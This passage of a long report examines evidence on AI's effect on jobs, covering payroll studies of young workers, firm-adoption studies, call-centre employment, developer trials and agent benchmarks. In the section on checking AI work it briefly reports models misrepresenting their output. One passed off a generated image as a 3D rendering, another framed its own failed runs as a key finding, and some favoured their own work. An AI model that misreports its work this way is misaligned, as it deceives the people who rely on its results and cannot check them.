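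Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 jobs young workers held in the exposed groups in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, about 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been had employment kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups.

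The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. The first version of the study gave 13 percent for that month, but that figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with the new 19 percent overstates how fast the gap has widened. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that young people's employment in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of contraction.

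Employment losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to hand over whole tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates Claude conversations that automate a task from those in which the user and the model work on it together. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations with automation scores one standard deviation higher. The effect shrank steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people collaborated with the model.

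One possible reason is that beginners rely mostly on knowledge from courses and manuals, which language models also learn from, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. A junior claims handler may know the policy wording, and a senior one may also know which repair shops pad their bills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found patterns consistent with this, but young people's losses in jobs that depend on formal knowledge were no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

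Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. These records count more directly than OpenAI's hiring plan against the claim that AI has already put a large part of the workforce out of work, but they also make it harder to argue that AI has had no effect on employment.

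### The dispute over the cause

Several other changes around the time ChatGPT appeared could each have reduced the hiring of young programmers, even without AI. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months earlier. Technology companies were about to cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. A change to Section 174 of the tax code also stopped companies from immediately deducting their research costs, including the cost of software development.

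Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by accounting for them one at a time in the comparison. The table shows the change in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms in ADP's records since 2018.

| Factor taken into account | Relative change in employment, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
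| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Scope for remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap between occupations with high and low AI exposure. Occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the low-exposure group more. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The timing is stronger evidence, because rates peaked and then fell while the gap kept widening.

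To test the over-hiring explanation, the researchers left out all computer occupations, which hardly changed the result, and then all technology firms, which made the gap only slightly smaller. They use the same results to answer the tax explanation, since a tax on software development may explain why a company hires fewer young programmers, but not why there are too few jobs for young receptionists or bookkeepers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has widened since then, though hiring could take time to recover.

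Education is a much more serious problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for education halves the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. With all three factors included, the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from anything else that has happened to graduates. For example, employers may think that people who studied during the pandemic learned less.

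But if AI is best at the knowledge colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for education removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure. They therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, and there it extends to people aged up to 30, which is hard to explain by worse college teaching.

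The parallel trends assumption does not hold well either. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, when many office workers could keep their jobs by working from home, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points further, which a return to pre-pandemic levels cannot explain.

Even so, AI probably did not cause all of the later fall. With the fullest set of controls in a February 2026 update, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the ADP figures, attributes the earlier losses mostly to other causes. That timing is plausible, because few employers could have replaced many people with the chatbots of early 2023.

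In another study, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and attributed much of the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may come from the data or from how each team defined a junior employee. Brynjolfsson's team used age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role.

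ADP's clients may also not resemble the rest of the country, since they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 points behind those in the least exposed in ADP's data, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. The 2.2-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

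The two sources nearly agree about professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers gained ground in the survey but lost some in the payroll data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that young people who would once have joined ADP's clients are joining small new firms, which ADP's sample largely misses.

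In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the patterns as "not causal estimates" of AI's effect. The evidence is strong enough to reject interest rates or a lingering slump in the technology industry as the whole explanation. It does not convincingly separate AI's effect from other changes in the job market for graduates, and the 19 percent figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

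### Recent graduates in 2026

If AI is closing off entry-level work, people leaving college in 2026 should be among the first affected. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

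Unemployment among young graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper from the same month, reports worse outcomes. It groups graduates by major and finds that initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13 percent lower for those from the majors most exposed to AI. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries.

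These results can be compatible. A computer science graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead does not add to the unemployment rate, but earns less and is missing from software companies' payroll records. Fairlie and Wu also averaged over all majors, so a loss among computer science graduates would be hard to see among the many who studied nursing or education. The survey includes too few people in their early twenties to measure small changes in single occupations. Fairlie and Wu's findings are good evidence against a sudden employment crisis for graduates but much weaker evidence against a gradual loss of particular jobs.

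### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure to AI does not show whether employers use it, so some researchers compare firms that adopted it with firms that did not, and their results conflict.

Lichtinger and Hosseini used American résumés and job postings. They classed a firm as an adopter if it advertised for generative-AI integrators, people who build the technology into the firm's work. A year and a half after early 2023, junior employment at adopters had fallen roughly 9 percent relative to non-adopters, according to a summary in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026).

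A job advertisement is an imperfect sign of adoption. A firm that gives every employee a standard chatbot may never need an integrator, so it would count as a non-adopter. Firms that advertise for integrators may be technology companies that had other reasons to stop recruiting juniors. The fall came by the middle of 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now. Some of it may reflect cuts made in anticipation of AI, rather than work that AI had already taken over.

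In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard had a better measure of adoption. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their chatbot use and their employers' policies, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and office clerks.

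Two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish workers who used chatbots earned and worked no more or less than comparable workers who did not. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Changes in total employment, hiring and departures did not differ between the two groups of workplaces either.

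This comparison is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the fall in jobs for young people, at least until the end of 2024. If AI were doing the work of junior staff, the fall should have been steepest where staff used it most. The comparison could still miss an effect if AI hurts firms that don't use it, for example because they lose business to firms that do. It could also miss the effect of employers stopping hiring because they expected AI to improve. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

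In more recent Danish data, by contrast, Bonin and colleagues found an 11 percent employment shortfall at early adopters by late 2025. The shortfall came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, where employment was about 15 percent below those firms' own trend. Larger adopters did not shrink, although they moved some employment out of exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment was about 25 percent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 percent below trend in others.

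Later data explain only part of the conflict, because Bonin and colleagues already found a gap of about 6 percent two years after adoption. The two teams also defined adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbot use. Bonin and colleagues used an official survey of firms and selected those that first reported any use of AI in 2023.

There is some reason to doubt the larger effect, because Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's expected path from 2021 and 2022 alone, when many businesses were growing unusually fast after the pandemic. A small firm that had just expanded quickly might both try new software and slow down soon afterwards, so the calculation would show a fall that AI had not caused. But the fall was concentrated in exposed occupations, as would be expected if AI were displacing workers, and a general slowdown is a less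 likely explanation for that pattern.

French data fall somewhere in between. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. It found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. In the United States, as described above, firms that spent heavily on AI later grew. Young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground in all three countries, but researchers do not agree that the firms using AI are responsible.

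### Jobs that employers never filled

Almost all the studies that find a loss of jobs trace it to lower hiring. In the ADP data, young people in occupations highly exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. The two groups' hiring rates diverged after 2022. Bonin and colleagues found the same in Denmark, where the number of employees who had been at an AI-adopting firm for less than two years fell about 24 percent below trend. In France, contract terminations declined along with hiring.

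A hypothetical company has 100 junior analysts, and a fifth of them leave each year for other jobs or promotions. It hires 20 replacements a year until 2023, when it starts using AI to draft reports and cuts hiring to 15 a year.

- After one year it has 100 − 20 + 15 = 95 junior analysts.
- After two years it has 95 − 19 + 15 = 91.
- After three years it has about 91 − 18 + 15 = 88.

The company has cut its junior staff by 12 percent without laying anyone off. It has made no announcement for Challenger to count, and it could truthfully tell the New York Fed that AI had led to no layoffs. The 15 people it would otherwise have hired over those three years cannot know that AI is the reason they were not.

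*AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the entry of 22- to 25-year-olds into highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 14 percent since 2022, which is consistent with the payroll data. The figure probably comes from *Labor market impacts of AI*, a 2026 report by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic. Anthropic, like Altman, has reasons both to play up and to play down AI's effect on jobs, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict.

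Hiring can also fall for reasons other than AI. Since 2022, American employers have hired and dismissed fewer people overall. This hurts young people most, because more of them need someone to hire them, while older employees only need to keep the jobs they have. The effect could be larger in occupations exposed to AI, because more of their workers start after college, at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start at similar ages regardless of the job's exposure to AI.

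The ADP figures also show why a loss of this size would barely appear in national statistics. Of every 1,000 employees in the sample in November 2022, about 74 were aged 22 to 25, and about 42 of those worked in the two most exposed groups. By June 2026 that number had fallen to about 37. If it had kept pace with employment among other young workers, it would have risen to about 46, so the shortfall is roughly 9 jobs for every 1,000 employees.

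Those 9 built up over 43 months, or about 0.2 a month. Employers nationally make more than a million layoffs and discharges a month, or over 7 for every 1,000 private-sector employees. Even if the whole shortfall had come from layoffs, the monthly layoff rate would hardly have changed. The national unemployment rate was 4.4 percent in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If all the missing young workers had stayed unemployed, they would account for less than one percentage point of that rate, and many of them will have taken other jobs or gone back to college.

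### The mix of occupations and pay

Another approach tracks how the whole workforce divides among occupations, without using comparison groups. If AI were replacing many clerks and programmers, their shares of employment should shrink unusually fast. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured the occupational mix for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable, as they wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix was changing about as it had when personal computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

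This is useful evidence against mass displacement, because it covers the whole economy and does not depend on choosing the right comparison group. But it would miss much of what the payroll studies found. If a bank stops hiring 23-year-old programmers and keeps more of its 40-year-old ones, for example, programmers' share of its workforce stays the same. The comparison with computers and the internet is also less reassuring than it sounds, because both changed office work enormously, but over many years. And the 33 months ended in the summer of 2025, when AI agents were much less capable than they are now.

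AI might also reduce pay before it reduces jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023 in occupations where people used Claude heavily, and found no detectable effect on employment. Wage growth fell by 24.3 percent for service workers and did not change significantly for top earners.

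Their explanation is that firms keep the gains from AI by holding down wages. The payroll data do not support this well, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Low-paid service workers had also received unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, so their wage growth was likely to slow afterwards with or without AI. Neither of the two studies of AI-adopting firms in Denmark found an effect on wages.

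### Call centres

Displacement should be easiest to find in customer service, because much of the work consists of answering typed or spoken questions and companies have used AI for it since at least 2024, when Klarna introduced its assistant. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarter-end figures since 2009 that Revelio Labs compared with those of a year earlier, only the latest eight showed a fall.

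Eight consecutive falls after more than a decade of growth are unlikely to be due to chance. The decline began in rich countries while AI chatbots were spreading. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

Revelio Labs relies largely on public profiles, the same kind of data behind its implausible headcount for OpenAI. Call-centre workers in poorer countries may be less likely than engineers to have a profile or keep it up to date. As with OpenAI, the direction of change is more credible than the exact figure.

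By contrast, the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, one of the world's largest centres for outsourced customer service, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry's association reported about 60,000 additional workers that year, an increase of roughly 3 percent. These figures include accounting, software and other office services, so call centre employment could still be shrinking. Companies in rich countries may also be moving their remaining calls to cheaper places, in which case part of the decline in those countries is due to offshoring, not AI.

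The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports, using American payroll records, that the number of customer service representatives in their twenties has fallen noticeably at ADP's clients, while the number of older ones has grown. If companies were simply closing call centres or moving them abroad, older representatives should have lost jobs too. A more likely explanation is that software now takes the simple calls that beginners used to answer and leaves complaints and complicated cases to experienced staff. Firms that hire fewer people for any reason would also end up with an older workforce, but employment of young workers has not fallen in the same way in jobs less exposed to AI, such as stock clerk.

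Call-centre work is therefore the most likely example of a whole occupation where AI has begun to reduce employment. So far the loss is about one job in twenty over nearly three years, much less than many people predicted.

### Jobs that AI creates

AI also creates work, but there is less evidence for this. Examples include OpenAI's technical ambassadors and the integrators whom Lichtinger and Hosseini looked for in job postings. However, AI has made job advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that employers now post more vacancies and are less intent on filling them. A rise in AI-related postings may therefore exaggerate the number of people who get such jobs.

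Junior employment fell at the same firms that advertised for integrators, and the graduates they did not hire are unlikely to qualify for the integrator jobs.

Much of the new work never appears as a vacancy, because existing employees do it. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks at workplaces that promoted the technology, compared with 8 percent at workplaces that did not. These tasks included checking AI output, writing rules for its use and fitting it into office routines. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, new tasks like these raise the demand for labour, but here they have added duties to existing jobs without measurably adding jobs or hours.

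Some workers also used AI to move into better occupations. Danish chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, most often to IT support or office work, where employers rarely require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of them to raise average earnings. Ambitious people may also be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

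In March, Semafor reported manual jobs in data center construction alongside Goldman Sachs's forecast of more demand for AI skills. These construction jobs are real, but electricians and builders leave when a site is finished, and running a data center takes far fewer people than building one. Whether the work lasts depends on how long technology companies keep building, rather than on how many tasks their AI can do.

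These jobs mostly go to different people from those who lose out. In ADP's data, 65 percent of women aged 22 to 25 work in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with just over half of men the same age. In the most exposed group, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared, and young men's by 2.5 percent. Construction workers are overwhelmingly men, and AI companies mainly want experienced engineers and salespeople. A 23-year-old in Ohio who cannot find a first office job gains little from construction jobs in Texas or a vacancy at OpenAI in San Francisco, even if the national total of jobs stays the same.

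## Experiments and tests of AI doing the work

Futurism doubted executives who blamed AI for layoffs, citing the technology's persistent shortcomings. If AI could not do the work, it could not have replaced the workers. Payroll records are a poor test of this argument because they show who has a job, not what AI can do. Better evidence comes from experiments that give AI tools to some workers and not to others, and from tests that give an AI agent a complete piece of work and judge the result. On this evidence, Futurism was mostly right about whole jobs in March 2026. Its argument has become much weaker since, although agents working alone still fail at most of the projects that researchers give them.

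### Trials with workers

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known field study, though the technology it tested is now dated. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that began introducing an AI assistant in late 2020. The assistant used an early version of OpenAI's GPT models to suggest replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Beginners gained the most, while the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

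A 15 percent productivity gain would let a company handle the same number of issues with 13 percent fewer hours of work, but the study did not measure whether the company then needed fewer people. Its result for beginners seems to clash with the payroll data on young customer service workers, possibly because the assistant in the study only suggested replies, whereas newer software answers many customers itself.

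Early results for programmers were worse. Between February and June 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to distrust what workers and executives report about their own gains. The blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) says that critics of AI hype seized on the result while its opponents dismissed the method.

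METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February, a month before the Financial Times report.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

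Both newer estimates suggest that AI sped developers up, but neither rules out that it made no difference. The estimates are probably also too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them told METR that they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to participate.

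Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves 15 of the 100 hours. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, METR will find no saving.

Timings had also become unreliable, since some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. The trials could not have proved any executive's claim in March that AI was making programmers far more productive, but the 19 percent slowdown was no longer a reliable description of current tools either.

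We found no randomised trial that used the AI agents of late 2026. METR is considering other study designs, such as giving all developers the same fixed tasks, or having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. For newer models, the best evidence comes from tests in which AI does the work alone.

### Tests of complete pieces of work

OpenAI introduced a test called GDPval in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations set tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the human in about 71 percent of comparisons. That score is a year old and is a poor measure of today's models, but it gives a fair idea of what OpenAI could claim shortly before its hiring plan became public.

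The same model succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in another test, the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects, most of them from online freelance platforms. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, animations, music and web applications. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good.

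The gap between 71 and 2.5 percent comes largely from the choice of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and the model gets what it needs at the start. Many of the freelance projects require specialised programs and a set of files that fit together. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that both sets of tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

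Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The index launched in October 2025, and the largest jump in scores came in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

| Date | Best agent's model | Projects automated | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Launch leader | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
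| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

The autumn figure comes from Scale Labs' leaderboard, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.83 percent, one project behind. The figure may already be out of date, because the top three include neither of the flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

Part of the rise came from a much stronger test set-up rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that each agent in the July tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. An employer could build the same set-up, so it is reasonable to count those gains. The failures were still obvious to a specialist. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone, Fable 5 produced a far better model than earlier systems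 had, but the prongs were too crudely rounded for any jeweller to accept.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to a job than freelance projects are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, in five areas ranging from designing graphics to planning research. Each of six models received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, meeting 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported about 82 percent for Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

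None of the six models in the November test met the full employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data center. A score of 82 percent does not mean AI could do 82 percent of Epoch's work, since the requirements it misses may be the hardest. An employee whose work met only four-fifths of the requirements would also have to revise it.

The finding that AI met the standard on no task depends partly on which tasks were kept in the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers drop each task once AI has mastered it, the models will keep failing all the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the job.

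In March 2026 Futurism had good grounds for doubting that AI could replace whole jobs. The best agents were failing at 96 percent or more of the freelance projects they were tested on. In February a researcher at Epoch AI had tried to hand his own work over to AI, which failed every task. But those failures did not refute more modest claims, such as Jack Dorsey's at Block that a smaller team could get more done with AI, because an agent that cannot finish a project alone may still save time for a person who can.

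Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that by December the newest models were almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and that their weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. Citing AI's flaws in general was a reasonable argument in March, but that argument now needs to name the work in question.

### From a finished task to a job cut

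An employer that wants to remove a job has to know that the AI's work is good, and somebody has to check it. Suppose a client lets an agent attempt a typical 11.5-hour project, spends one hour checking the result, and has a person do the whole project if the agent has failed. With a success rate of p, the expected human time is:

Hours = 1 + (1 − p) × 11.5

| Success rate | Expected human hours |
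|---|---|
| No AI | 11.5 |
| 4.17% (best before July 2026) | 12.0 |
| 21.25% (autumn 2026) | 10.1 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 3.3 |

At March's success rates, trying the agent first would have wasted time, but by autumn it would have saved about 12 percent. The agent breaks even at a success rate of about 9 percent, so AI can improve at a kind of work for years before it is worth using, and then quickly become useful. The one-hour checking time is an invented figure. People can also often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, which would make AI worth using sooner.

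Checking the work is also hard to hand to AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set it up to agree with human evaluators on older models. On two newer models, it overstated the share of acceptable projects by a factor of two to three. For example, GPT-5.5 had passed off a generated picture as a rendering of its 3D model of a bathroom, which only someone who opened the 3D model could detect. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

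Some of this checking turns into paid jobs, though not always good ones. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays a Guardian report that advertisements for people to clean up AI output have risen 87 percent. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for the work. OpenAI's technical ambassadors could do the same kind of work for better pay at a large customer, testing an agent on thousands of past cases and deciding which of its answers a person must still read.

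Rare errors can cost more than all the routine savings. Suppose an insurer's agent saves $20 on each claim but mishandles one in 1,000, at an average cost of $30,000. The errors cost an average of $30 per claim, so the insurer loses $10 per claim even though the agent is right 99.9 percent of the time. It could let the agent settle only small claims, where mistakes are cheap, and keep its clerks for the rest.

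Some errors are also difficult to recognise. When Epoch had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the summary would have had no reason to suspect that the finding was false. Customers need to know where an agent tends to make such errors, and the supplier's own engineers are well placed to tell them. This gives OpenAI a reason to hire such engineers for as long as the agents it sells need supervision.

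Most jobs also involve other people. A claims clerk waits for the garage's estimate, calms an angry customer and asks a colleague about an odd clause. If a claim takes ten days and only two hours of that is spent reading documents, an agent that reads instantly hardly shortens the process. Mollick excludes such work from his judgement of the newest models, and notes that in most jobs "using a computer" is only one task among many. Someone from OpenAI may have to persuade the insurer's security department to give the agent access to its records, and agree with the garages on a format the agent can read.

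On the Remote Labor Index, AI agents do no worse on projects that took professionals longer. They can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A job that includes tasks AI can't do reliably still needs a person, even if AI does the work that took up most of the hours.

Finally, the employer has to rearrange the remaining work. If AI saves each of five clerks a fifth of the week, the insurer has saved one clerk's worth of time, but it saves a salary only if four people can take over everything the fifth still does. That may be easy if all five handle the same kind of claim, but impossible if each has a skill the others lack, such as speaking Portuguese or handling marine insurance. Otherwise the time goes into better service, longer breaks or work that nobody had got round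 to. Companies pay consultants to redesign jobs so that the saved hours add up, and OpenAI's on-site specialists and the consulting firms in its Frontier Alliance were to help with this, among other things.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (August 2026) describes a survey of 1,106 employed American adults in which one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. This could plausibly lead to displacement, because the colleague loses some work without any manager deciding to cut a job, but it may not if the colleague has plenty else to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) reports that projects involving AI on the freelance platform Upwork had larger budgets and more hours, so some contractors are gaining work from AI while others lose it. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and clients may be adding AI to projects that would have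 been large anyway.

### Whether it makes sense to cut jobs in advance

An executive who accepts these findings could still defend cutting jobs before AI is ready. Agents are improving quickly, so an employer that plans its staffing around what they could do last spring will plan badly. The number of freelance projects that the best agent could complete rose from 6 to 51 in about a year. OpenAI's models are also getting faster at operating ordinary programs. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

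The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's costs at $150 per project. If every attempt had reached the cap, the total would have come to nearly $950 for each of the 38 successes, on projects with a median value of $200. The real cost was lower because many attempts stopped short of the cap, but it could still have been too high to replace the freelancers. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, prices for a given level of AI performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. If the price fell by 90%, even the upper estimate would be about $95 per success.

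Reorganising a large company can take years, so a company that waits until AI fully meets its standard will start late. Hong and colleagues expect employers to hand over tasks one after another as AI becomes good enough at each. On this view, laying people off in anticipation of better AI is a sensible bet on a clear trend, and Futurism's point about AI's shortcomings doesn't count against it, because the executives are betting on next year's AI.

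But a good forecast does not by itself justify dismissing anyone early, though it can justify not hiring. Suppose a trained clerk brings in $1,000 a month more than the insurer pays, and managers are certain that AI will take over the job in 18 months. If they dismiss the clerk today, the insurer loses $18,000. If recruiting and training a new clerk costs $30,000, the insurer would earn back only $18,000 before AI took over, so hiring one would lose it $12,000.

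This fits the payroll studies, which mostly find less hiring and few additional layoffs. It also makes Altman's caution in January 2026 look more reasonable than many of the layoffs announced in anticipation of AI. Cutting a clerk's job in advance can still make sense, even when AI is not nearly ready, if the clerk already costs more than the work is worth or the company needs the money to install the software.

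It is also uncertain when AI will be able to do the work. An employer that cuts staff too early may lose customers and then have to rehire, as Klarna did, while waiting too long means paying some unnecessary wages. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) describes research that found AI is improving broadly across workplace tasks rather than in sudden shocks, which gives companies time to prepare. If that continues, an insurer can test an AI agent on real claims every few months and stop replacing clerks who leave once the results are good enough.

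Even if OpenAI's managers expected AI to take over some of the jobs soon, hiring in March made sense if the recruits would bring in enough revenue to cover their cost within months. This is quite possible in a market growing as fast as OpenAI's. A slow-growing insurer with the same forecast could reasonably stop hiring, because its recruits might take longer to cover their cost.
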